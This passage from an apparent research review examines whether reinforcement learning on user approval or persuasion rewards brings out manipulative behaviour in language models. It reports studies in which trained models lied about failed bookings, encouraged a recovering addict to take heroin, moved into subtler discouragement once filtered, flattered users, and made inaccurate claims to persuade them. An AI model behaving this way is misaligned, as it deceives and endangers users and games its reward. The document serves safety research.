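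| Therapy talk, 2% vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The model that learned to lie about bookings scored exactly the same as the untrained one. Adding safety data made the therapy model score better than the original on all three tests but did little to stop the harmful advice.

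### Selection or a gradual climb

Agreement with users on political questions is the clearest case of selection. The model often agreed before this training began, so high ratings could reinforce a behavior that was already common.

Lying about bookings is harder to classify. It must have been rare at first, since the starting model behaved acceptably in almost every booking conversation. But this procedure can quickly make a rare lie common. If 1% of replies are lies and all of them are rated in the top sixteenth, lies make up 16% of the thumbs-up examples. Even a lie that appears once in 1,000 replies would probably turn up several times in a round of several thousand conversations.

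The model could also have learned to lie gradually. In one example, a user asks about a film festival and the tool returns an error. The starting model calls this "just a minor hiccup" and says it will try again. A reply that left out the error might be rated slightly higher, and one that invented festival dates might be rated higher still. Williams and colleagues lean towards this kind of explanation, suggesting that KTO may be good at detecting which subtle changes to harmless replies raise the rating. The speed of the change is consistent with either explanation.

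Repeated small shifts in training can take a model far from where it began. Suppose a model's replies vary along a bell curve in how strongly they encourage a bad habit. If users give higher ratings to stronger encouragement, the top-rated sixteenth of replies will average about two standard deviations above the mean. Suppose each round of training moves the model's average halfway there, by one standard deviation, without changing the spread. After five rounds, none of which needs more than a few thousand samples, the average reply encourages the habit so strongly that the starting model would have matched it only about once in 3.5 million attempts.

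Dog breeding works in a similar way. By repeatedly choosing the smallest animals, breeders eventually produced the chihuahua, which is smaller than any wolf ever was. Each step has to be rewarded, as in the gradual evolution of parasites. This gradual change is also consistent with the formula for reweighting a policy by reward, since applying the formula five times has the same effect as applying it once with rewards five times as large. But a series of small steps doesn't require the model to sample the extreme replies at the outset, as a single large step would.

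The best evidence that harmful behavior climbs during training comes from an experiment meant to prevent it. Williams and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. One version of the filter scored harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2, about what the model scored in therapy conversations before this training. The conversations that passed were much less harmful than the model's average output. The model still learned to give extremely harmful advice, and by the end the filter was rejecting nearly all of its therapy conversations.

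Selection among complete replies cannot easily explain this, because the worst replies hardly ever entered training as good examples. Williams and colleagues think that the model saw slightly harmful replies rated above harmless ones and extrapolated. Selective breeding could not extrapolate so far. If a breeder wanted small dogs but never bred from one under five kilos, the puppies would grow to average at least five kilos, and no more than about half would end up below that weight. KTO may overshoot because it trains the model away from low-rated replies as well as towards high-rated ones, so the model can keep moving in that direction past the examples it was given.

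The head start still matters here, because a model can only extrapolate towards something it can write. Pushing a randomly initialised network in the same direction would not produce a fluent argument for taking heroin before a restaurant review. In the earlier steering experiments with OLMo 3, a direction for sycophancy formed early in pretraining and still worked in the released model. Approval training may move a model along a direction like this. If so, the training determines how far the model moves, but most of the resulting behaviour comes from human text.

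Behaviour also spread between settings. A model trained only on action advice consistently lied about bookings, although nobody had rewarded it for lying. This is hard to explain if lying has to develop separately through its own series of rewarded steps. It fits better with training that strengthens a broad tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which includes lying about bookings.

However, models do not always progress from mild to severe behaviour. Williams and colleagues contrast their results with work by Denison and colleagues (2024), who designed a series of training tasks leading from sycophancy towards tampering with the model's own reward. Even with these intermediate tasks, models very rarely tampered with their reward.

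In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model began to discourage people from making them. The film festival user had wondered whether reading subtitles would be tiring. After filtered training, the model agreed that it could be and suggested trying a shorter film before buying tickets. The filter often missed this, even though it had been instructed to watch for hidden errors. In a talk called *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compared the process to whack-a-mole, since the ratings still favour manipulation after one form of it has gone. The discouragement appeared readily, probably because the user had already raised the doubt and the model only had to dwell on it.

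### When ratings favour agreement

The researchers decided what the simulated users in the experiment would like. No one sets the preferences in ordinary preference data, so something else must explain why that data would reward sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues, whose formula for the growth of sycophancy appeared earlier, trace the cause to a particular set of comparisons.

Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two responses' rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. If they prefer the first response 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and its reward is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1.

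When a user states a mistaken belief, a bias towards agreement shows up in comparisons between a response that accepts the mistake and one that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues sample responses from the starting model and average the log-odds in favour of the agreeing response over all such pairs. If the average is above zero, the learned reward favours agreement, and a small amount of optimisation makes the model more sycophantic. This result assumes that the reward model can represent people's preferences accurately. If it can't, the bias must be large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors for this to hold.

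The learned reward can favour correction even when people choose agreement in most comparisons. Suppose that in nine out of ten of these pairs, people choose the agreeing response 60% of the time, which gives log-odds of about 0.41 for agreement. In the tenth, the correction is so clear that they choose it 99% of the time, which gives about −4.60. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction. A few excellent corrections can therefore outweigh many mildly biased choices, provided that the starting model sometimes writes them.

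Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Raters may find an agreeable response kinder or more supportive, even when they don't share the user's mistaken belief. Or they may share the belief and choose the response that matches it. The second reason should matter most when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. They therefore conjecture, but don't test, that training on users' own ratings, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button, produces more sycophancy than training on other people's ratings.

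They also work out the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent sycophancy from increasing while changing the rest of the trained model as little as possible. Applying the penalty requires a program that recognises agreement, and they warn that training could teach the model to exploit that program's mistakes. The booking model similarly learned a form of manipulation that the filter did not recognise.

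These conditions are less useful for predicting the effect of many rounds of training. Developers can estimate the bias only from responses they have sampled, and a few dozen samples will not show how people would rate a response that the starting model gives once in a million attempts. After several rounds, that response may be common, and the estimate will be out of date.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

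On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Three days later, it began restoring the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. An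 earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's tests before release looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead.

This account suggests that training strengthened an existing tendency more than it built a new one gradually. A reward signal can restrain sycophancy only if the model already has some tendency towards it, and that tendency grew when the balance of rewards changed. But OpenAI did not publish rates from before and after the update, and it changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the user ratings contributed. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, said in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post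 Mortem* that he understood this to be the first time the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up data, and that he considered any use of such data risky. OpenAI's first statement, though, describes these ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models.

### Would real users reward the same things?

One objection to the simulated experiment is that its users rewarded manipulation because the researchers told them to. When asked how his team identified vulnerable users, Carroll said "we're setting it up ourselves". Other parts of the design also favoured manipulation. The booking tool always failed, and people who took a risk in the action-advice setting always enjoyed it. In every setting except action advice, the simulated user was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the model may have learned what pleases Llama rather than people.

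The objection is valid about how often real users would reward such replies, which the experiment cannot show. It is weaker against the findings about search. The researchers chose which replies would earn high ratings, but the model had to produce those replies itself, either by sampling them or by reaching them gradually. The researchers also did not intend the model to become more extreme than its filtered examples, or to lie about bookings after training on something else.

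The design may have made the search too easy, though. Users in the therapy setting often supply both the harmful plan and an excuse for it. One chef with a history of overdose says that heroin used to help him create his best dishes and asks whether he should take a little before a critic's visit. The trained model tells him he is right and repeats his reason. Chat models already tend to accept a user's framing, so training had to change the starting model only slightly to produce this reply. Persuading someone who had never considered heroin would have required a much larger change.

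Williams and colleagues did not experiment on real people, because of the cost and because encouraging harmful behaviour would be unethical. They instead cite a user study by Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human feedback can lead a model to mislead paid raters about whether its answers are correct. Paid raters should be harder to exploit individually, because the model usually knows nothing about them. The GPT-4o update is further evidence that real users may approve of a more sycophantic model, at least during a short trial.

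Evidence that training on real users' approval produces the severe forms is much weaker. In the conference version, Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. One, run by Chai Research, had trained its chatbots to keep people engaged. Williams and colleagues thought its published conversations resembled those of their own models. But companion apps also attract lonely users and let characters say things that a general assistant would not, so the same conversations could have happened without training on approval.

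## When models are trained to persuade

Training on approval rewards replies that users like. Some researchers have instead rewarded persuasion itself, scoring a message by whether it changes the listener's mind. This rewards an honest argument as readily as a guilt trip, so whether it brings out manipulative tactics the model already has depends on what persuades the listener. It also depends on whether the listener is a person or another language model.

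### Selecting among eleven tactics

In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three small chat models to convince a listener of false claims. Each claim was a simple fact with one detail changed, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris rather than Munich. The same model also played the listener, and a message succeeded if the listener then gave the false answer.

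The researchers wrote instructions for eleven tactics taken from research on how people persuade each other. For each of 3,000 claims, they compared messages that had succeeded with messages that had failed, and used preference optimisation to make the successful ones more likely. The trained models then wrote messages about 1,919 new claims with no instruction about tactics, and GPT-4o gave each message a single label. The table shows the main labels before and after training. (The counts are more reliable than the percentages printed beside them in the paper, some of which are ten times too large.)

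| Label | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Falcon 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 213 → 207 | 501 → 464 | 566 → 343 |
| Framing (stressing losses, emotions or morals) | 62 → 74 | 179 → 254 | 229 → 343 |
| Well-reasoned argument | 1,357 → 1,295 | 305 → 271 | 334 → 292 |
| Fluency (clear, rhythmic, memorable wording) | 33 → 59 | 161 → 178 | 241 → 279 |
| Repetition | 9 → 24 | 9 → 33 | 0 → 5 |
| No strategy | 30 → 32 | 461 → 374 | 185 → 76 |
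| Other strategy | 11 → 4 | 87 → 80 | 72 → 207 |
| Messages that succeeded | 29.0% → 30.2% | 44.4% → 40.8% | 68.1% → 69.6% |

Falcon's results look like selection because it flattered much less and used framing much more, and framing had worked better than flattery when the researchers told it which tactic to use. The counts imply that at least a fifth of Falcon's messages changed label, compared with about 5% for Llama.

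None of the models became much more persuasive. Llama's and Falcon's gains of one or two points could easily be chance, and Qwen got worse. A small gain is what we should expect for Falcon, because selection can add only as much as the available tactics differ in effectiveness, and they did not differ much. Falcon succeeded 73% of the time when told to use framing and 66% when told to flatter, so replacing 223 flattering messages with framing would raise its overall success rate by less than one point.

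Qwen's results show how a successful tactic can stay rare. Under instruction, repetition was its most successful tactic, at 55%, and flattery its least successful, at 34%. After training, Qwen used repetition nearly four times as often, but that was an increase from only 9 messages to 33, and flattery was still its most common tactic.

The experiment's design made selection the likely finding, because every training example was a message written either under one of the eleven instructions or with no tactic specified, which left training little opportunity to reward anything else. GPT-4o also labeled the messages from a list, so a new tactic could only appear as "other strategy". Falcon's count under that label nearly tripled, the only figure in the table that might reflect a new tactic. But a message that blends two familiar tactics could receive the same label, and GPT-4o's own messages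 received it 218 times without this training.

### Flattery that fails on a model

When Ju and colleagues told the models to flatter these listeners, all three persuaded them less often than they did with no instruction, although flattery works on people who like praise. The researchers also tested GPT-4o, whose success rate fell by nearly half or more on every type of claim.

Before training, flattery was nevertheless the most common label for both Qwen and Falcon. They were using a tactic that suits human listeners on a listener it doesn't persuade. Tactics learned from human text may not work on an automated judge, and training on that judge's verdicts will make the ones that fail rarer. Such training may also favour tactics that work mainly on models. Llama was most persuasive when it presented its claim as rare or exclusive information, but the same tactic barely helped Qwen or Falcon.

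Flattery may have failed partly because of the task. Praising someone's judgement gives them no reason to think that Eugen Roth lived in Paris. The experiment included no human listeners, who might have been just as unmoved. Model listeners can reward flattery in other settings, as the simulated users did in the approval experiments.

### Reinforcement learning against a model listener

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning in a set-up based on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a sender influences a rational receiver only by choosing what information to reveal.

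Partial disclosure can persuade better than either silence or full disclosure. Suppose that 30 of a dealer's 100 used cars are good, and that a buyer will take any car with at least a 50% chance of being good. If the dealer reveals nothing, he sells no cars, because each has only a 30% chance. If he reveals which cars are good, he sells those 30. If he instead announces a test that all 30 good cars pass, along with 30 of the 70 bad ones, then half of the cars that pass are good, and the buyer takes all 60. The dealer deceives no one, since the buyer knows exactly how the test works.

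In the experiment, a sender model argued for a claim, and a receiver model rated its support for the claim on a scale from 1 to 7. The sender's reward was the increase in that rating. The claims came mostly from online debates between people. Cheng and You trained a small sender, Llama 3.2 3B, on about 2,700 examples using two common RL methods, GRPO and PPO, while keeping the receiver fixed.

In three-round conversations, the sender's average gain rose from 0.21 points to 0.38 with either method. The sender also became more persuasive to two receivers it had not trained against. With PPO, its gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67 against Mistral 7B and from 0.80 to 0.86 against Qwen 2.5 7B. Cheng and You take this as evidence that the sender did not simply learn to exploit one receiver. But all three receivers are language models trained on similar text, so they may share weaknesses that people lack.

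The choice of receiver mattered much more than the training. The untrained sender moved the Mistral receiver more than six times as far as it moved the Llama receiver. Model size also mattered more than the training, since DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model with no training in this set-up, gained 1.27 points against the Llama receiver.

The published examples suggest that RL taught the small model to include more specific details. In one example, the claim was that ice melts when sufficiently heated. The receiver initially called itself neutral, though it also described the claim as basic science. The untrained sender wrote a short paragraph about thermodynamics, and the receiver stayed neutral. After PPO, the sender wrote a much longer message about temperatures, hydrogen bonds and the effect of salt, and the receiver moved towards agreement. The longer message also wrongly stated that the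 melting point of ice rises as the ice warms. In another example, a debate about children and smartphones, the GRPO-trained sender named two studies by author and year, while the untrained sender named none.

The starting model could already write longer and more detailed messages, so these examples fit selection of existing behavior better than invention of new behavior. They also fall short of Bayesian persuasion, in which the dealer commits to an honest test. The sender in this experiment could write anything, and its reward depended only on the receiver's reported support, so a made-up study would earn as much as a real one if the receiver believed it.

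To check their receiver against human judgement, Cheng and You asked 45 people to read 149 conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama receiver. The readers judged that the receiver had changed its opinion in a reasonable direction in 77% to 85% of cases, depending on the round. This is evidence that the receiver's responses look sensible to readers, but it doesn't establish that the messages would have persuaded those readers.

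### Imitation and selection with human listeners

Two studies measured changes in people's political attitudes, and they seem to disagree about whether imitation or selection makes a model more persuasive.

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political issues and report their views before and after. The texts came from GPT-4, a neutral source, or a version of Llama 3.1 8B at one of three points in its training. The researchers began with a copy of Llama already altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasively, so they trained it on web pages that promote conspiracy theories, which overcame the refusals. They then used supervised fine-tuning on arguments for various claims, and finally preference optimisation on pairs of arguments in which one had changed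 people's minds more than the other.

Imitating the arguments made the model 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive than the conspiracy training alone had. Preference optimisation added only 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But with about 175 people in each group, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24, so a modest benefit remains possible.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found the opposite pattern in a far larger study. They had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. To test imitation, the researchers fine-tuned two Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations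 from an earlier round. To test selection, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the software sent the one with the largest predicted shift.

Selection increased the average change in opinion by 2.32 percentage points, while imitation increased it by only 0.26, which could be chance. With selection, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's average effect on opinion rose from about 6 points to about 9, and it matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

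The two studies probably differ because imitation and selection had different scope to improve the models. Dalmiere and colleagues started with a model that had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, so it could learn a lot from examples of good arguments. They took the preference pairs for the last stage from the same collection of arguments, which left that stage little to add, and it didn't score anything the model itself had written. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned models that could already hold a conversation, using examples from other language models following similar instructions. But their reward model scored newly generated replies, using evidence of what had persuaded real people.

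The British study also gives a reason to treat the smaller study's results with caution. In the smaller study, texts that GPT-4 wrote to persuade and tailored to each reader worked no better than neutral ones, but in the British study, a fixed 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved people by around 7 points.

Choosing the best of 12 replies is the purest case of selection among these experiments, because it leaves the model unchanged. It can make a given reply at most 12 times as likely at any one turn, so a tactic that would appear in one reply in 10,000 could reach at most 12 in 10,000. The gain must therefore have come from things the Llama models already did fairly often. The gain was smaller for commercial models, averaging only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less to choose between.

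The study's largest training effect was a 3.5-point difference in persuasiveness in a direct comparison of two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using a hundred times as much computation to make today's largest models would add slightly less. The two versions were about the same size, so the difference presumably came from OpenAI's later training. This effect is the hardest in the study to explain because outsiders cannot tell whether that training selected persuasive behaviour the model already had, taught it to imitate examples, or produced new behaviour.

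### Facts rather than psychological tactics

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested which methods worked by giving models one of eight instructions at random. One simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could, and others described specific methods, such as telling stories or presenting facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts moved people the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Two methods with a strong basis in psychology, moral reframing and deep canvassing, moved people less than the plain instruction did. Moral reframing recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing draws people into talking about their own experiences.

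Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Across all the study's conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. Tailoring the message to the individual, which many people have feared would make AI especially manipulative, added less than half a point.

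The number of claims doesn't fully explain the gain from selection. When the reward model chose their replies, the Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would add about a third of a point, but the actual gain was 2.32. This estimate is rough because the 0.3 figure comes from comparing instructions rather than individual replies. Still, it suggests that the reward model also favoured something else, perhaps better-chosen facts or replies that answered the person's points more directly.

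These results complicate the head-start claim, whose conclusion applies only where the reward favours manipulation. Here, a reward for changing minds mostly favoured information. A model may have learned all the guilt trips and flattery that humans use and still use them little, if facts work better on a stranger discussing politics. Other goals might reward other tactics, since statistics are less useful for keeping a lonely user in a conversation or getting money out of a frightened one.

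Persuading with facts can also be dishonest. The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Selection reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, while imitation increased it by 4.9. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the study's most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, too many to check in a chat that lasts about nine minutes, and nearly 30% were inaccurate. This kind of persuasion borders on manipulation, because listeners can see that the model is trying to persuade them but cannot properly evaluate its claims.

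The falsehoods may be a by-product of training rather than something it selected for. If false claims were themselves more persuasive, a model told to invent facts should change more minds. Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to do this, and it was slightly less persuasive, though the difference could be chance. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Stronger evidence is that conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

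Piling up claims is an old debating tactic, and one of Ju and colleagues' eleven instructions is to give many shallow arguments so that their volume looks like proof. A language model could have learned this from online arguments, but people cannot match its speed. When told to use facts, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and few people could recall that many on an issue chosen at random.

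### Better than professional persuaders

Speed may help explain why AI now beats people who persuade for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments in which AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. They changed people's attitudes by 6.9 points, and AI changed them by 5.9 points more than that.

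A system can beat experts using the same methods they use. Canvassers learn to persuade by speaking to people, and when they type, they can't use their voice or face and are much slower. A language model has no such disadvantage, so the size of its lead over them is weak evidence that its methods are new.

In another experiment, AI and canvassers competed to raise real money for charity. The listeners then rated their conversation partner on 14 items that covered seven possible reasons for giving. These included giving information about the cause, stirring the listener's emotions, building from small commitments to larger ones, and prompting people to imagine regretting a refusal. Such ratings can show that an AI uses familiar methods more than a canvasser does, but they cannot detect a method that nobody thought to list.

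### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In all of these experiments, the models had a goal of persuading someone, but the head-start claim depends on what a model does without that goal.

Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Persuasion*, tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tries to persuade people without being asked to. They gave the model a claim and told it that it would talk with someone about it. A simulated user then rejected the claim, and the researchers recorded whether the model's first reply tried to persuade the user to accept it. They repeated the test after supervised fine-tuning on about 1,000 arguments about harmless topics, selected after removing arguments that relied on false claims.

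| Type of claim | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless fact | 91% | 93% |
| Harmless opinion | 59% | 72% |
| Conspiracy theory | 23% | 59% |
| Controversial issue | 78% | 77% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful act | 0% | 4% |

Qwen often tried to persuade users even before this training. It did so 91% of the time on harmless facts, which is benign because it was mostly correcting users who denied something true. The 23% rate on conspiracy theories is more worrying, and the behaviour occurs easily often enough to show up in even a short RL run.

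Fine-tuning on harmless arguments more than doubled that rate. It also led the model to argue for acts it had never defended before. When a user said kidnapping and torturing people was wrong, the original model agreed, but the fine-tuned one disagreed and suggested that such measures might sometimes be necessary to protect others.

The fine-tuned model's imitation spread beyond its examples. It seems to have learned from them to take a side, whereas the original model more often gave a balanced answer. Each example consisted of a claim followed by an argument for it, so the simplest explanation is that the model learned to defend any claim it was given, including a conspiracy theory. That explanation is incomplete, because it sometimes argued firmly against a claim.

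Chang and colleagues also tried steering the model with directions for an evil character, sycophancy and making things up, and with a fourth direction built from examples of persuasion attempts. None reliably made the model persuade more often, although the first three did bring out the expected traits. The failure of the sycophancy direction is easy to understand, because a sycophantic model is unlikely to argue with a user who has just rejected a claim. The failure of the persuasion direction is more surprising, and it suggests that no single internal setting controls a model's readiness to persuade.

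The experiment used one small model and included no RL, but it is directly relevant to the behavior RL would start from. The arguments came from Anthropic's public dataset of arguments by people and language models, which Dalmiere and colleagues also used. A developer who fine-tuned a shopping assistant on similar material could make it try to persuade users more often, without being asked, on subjects unrelated to shopping. If RL later rewarded the assistant for changing minds, there would be far more attempts to select from than the original model would have produced.

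## Whether reinforcement learning can create a strategy

The approval and persuasion experiments don't show whether RL can invent a strategy, because nobody can list everything the starting models could already do. Researchers have studied this more closely in mathematics, programming and tool use, where a program can check each answer and extra attempts are easy to run. They still disagree, partly because they count different things as new.

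### Solutions that a model rarely finds

A model that fails a problem on its first attempt may still solve it occasionally. To measure this, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds. If each sample succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average (p = 0.001), it will almost always fail a test that allows one attempt. With 1,024 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1,024, or about 64%. RL could make that solution common without creating a new strategy.

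Researchers average pass@k over a set of problems, and the ranking of two models can reverse as k grows. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts. After RL, it solves one of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. With a single attempt, the average score rises from 1% to 45%. With 1,024 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one.

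### Evidence that RL narrows a model's range

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this reversal in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested models before and after RL on maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell.

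With enough attempts, a model may guess the right number after faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems that the models solved. In a set of school maths problems, the base model produced correct working at least once for 24 of the 25 problems it rarely got right. The programming results followed the same pattern, although a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of software tests.

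One paper concludes that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the model loses some others. Distillation, in which a model imitates worked solutions from a stronger model, did extend the range of problems the weaker model could solve. If manipulation works the same way, testers who sampled the starting model often enough could find every tactic that RL might bring out.

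Yue and colleagues also used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. For two competition problems, the trained model's solutions had no higher perplexity under the base model than the base model's own likelier solutions. This is weaker evidence than the sampling results because an average can hide one decisive step. If the base model gives a single step in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a million, that step raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

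### Combining known skills

One reply is that these RL runs were too short. Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in their ProRL study that, after prolonged training, a model could solve some problems that its base model had failed despite extensive sampling. Yue and colleagues leave this possibility open. When they increased the number of samples per problem in training from 8 to 32, the trained model improved slightly but still solved fewer problems than its base model at large k.

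Another reply is that RL can build new skills by combining old ones, as Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported for an artificial task. *Composition-RL* (2026) tests this on maths by joining two problems, so that the model needs the first answer to solve the second. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 69%, compared with 40% after RL on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%. These are average scores per attempt, so they do not show whether the models could have solved the chains before RL if given more attempts.

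*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a number puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After RL, the model could solve puzzles with more numbers than it had trained on, and puzzles that required expressions of unfamiliar shapes. It learned expressions that divide into parts of similar size before it learned lopsided ones.

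Other results are less encouraging. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two maths skills separately often scored above 69% on each but almost always failed when a problem needed both. On problems that called for a different kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Krishnamurthy and colleagues, whose models learned to match forward or backward working to each arithmetic problem, also tried chains of problems. RL taught the model to solve chains of three to five when SFT had included chains of two, but brought no improvement when SFT had included only single problems, although the model could do each part.

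The training tasks may explain much of this disagreement. The models in *OMEGA* never practised the combination, whereas those in *Composition-RL* earned rewards for it. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on separate skills may not be enough for the combination, while training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also rewarded combinations, but their RL tasks began with three parts, so their model may have succeeded too rarely to learn.

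Rewarding a model for single persuasive messages may teach it little about combining tactics over a long conversation. A reward at the end of the conversation would be more likely to teach this, provided the model sometimes succeeded.

### A language with known rules

It is hard to tell whether a strategy is new to a model trained on much of the internet. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by inventing a small language and training a model only on that language. The language's rules replace strings of letters with single letters, or the reverse. For example, if the rules allow *ae* to become *c* and *bc* to become *a*, the word *bae* can become *bc* and then *a*.

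Every step in the pretraining text applied a single rule. In RL, the model received a longer word and had to shrink it to a particular letter within 256 tokens. It earned a reward of 1 if its steps linked up and ended on the right letter, even if some broke the rules. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time took more than 256 tokens, so the model needed a shortcut, such as turning *bae* directly into *a*. Because the researchers knew every rule, they could classify each step as an ordinary step, a legal shortcut or a mistake.

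Given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 10 of 16 problems at the easiest of five levels and none of the 32 at the two hardest. After RL, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on the three easier levels. During training, it first improved at ordinary steps. Legal shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered ordinary steps by about iteration 12,500. By the end, most of the shortcuts it used were ones it had found earlier.

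Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a model to imitate its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first, then stalled, having picked up many illegal steps. Suppose two of four attempts at a problem succeed, and an illegal step appears in one of the successes and both failures. Imitation trains the model on every step of the successful attempts, including the illegal one. GRPO, the RL method they used, compares the successes with the failures. The illegal step appears in half of the successes but all of the failures, so GRPO makes it less likely.

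These results count against the view that RL only makes complete solutions more frequent. The base model had learned the rules, but it almost never completely solved the hardest problems. RL probably still found each shortcut by chance. It sampled four attempts per problem, so by iteration 12,500 it had made at least 50,000 attempts, far more than the base model's 1,024 at any one problem. RL could then build longer solutions from shortcuts it had found one at a time.

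Pretraining affected whether models developed shortcuts. Models that had seen many shrinking steps in a row later developed them, while a comparison model that had seen a similar number of steps, but fewer in succession, developed far fewer. Human text has this helpful structure for manipulation, because novels, transcripts and accounts of scams show how one move leads to the next.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, which had to simplify logic circuits within 128 tokens. They replaced the names of the logical operations with unfamiliar symbols and used SFT to teach it only single steps. The model rarely solved circuits that needed shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts at each.

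RL also led the model to use a shortcut that the training circuits had never required, and the model applied it correctly in 7 of the 9 circuits where it would help. This shortcut closely resembled the rewarded ones, since they all remove a part of the circuit whose value never changes. The model never used a different kind of shortcut that would have helped in 11 circuits. Training had not required that one either, so the result shows a limit on how far the model generalized rather than on what RL could have taught it.

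### When the first part of a strategy pays

Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that RL created no new strategies. Their clearest negative result comes from a model that SFT had taught only to work forwards. RL then trained it on longer problems that required recovering an unknown starting number. It solved 11% of them both before and after RL, compared with 96% for a model that could only work backwards. Working backwards would therefore have received much more reward, but RL did not produce it in as many as 256,000 attempts.

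The result most likely differs from the one in the invented language because a single shortcut there could earn a reward by itself. A problem that was one step too long needed only one shortcut, and the model could then reuse that shortcut on a harder problem that needed two. Working backward probably earns no reward until the model does it for the whole problem.

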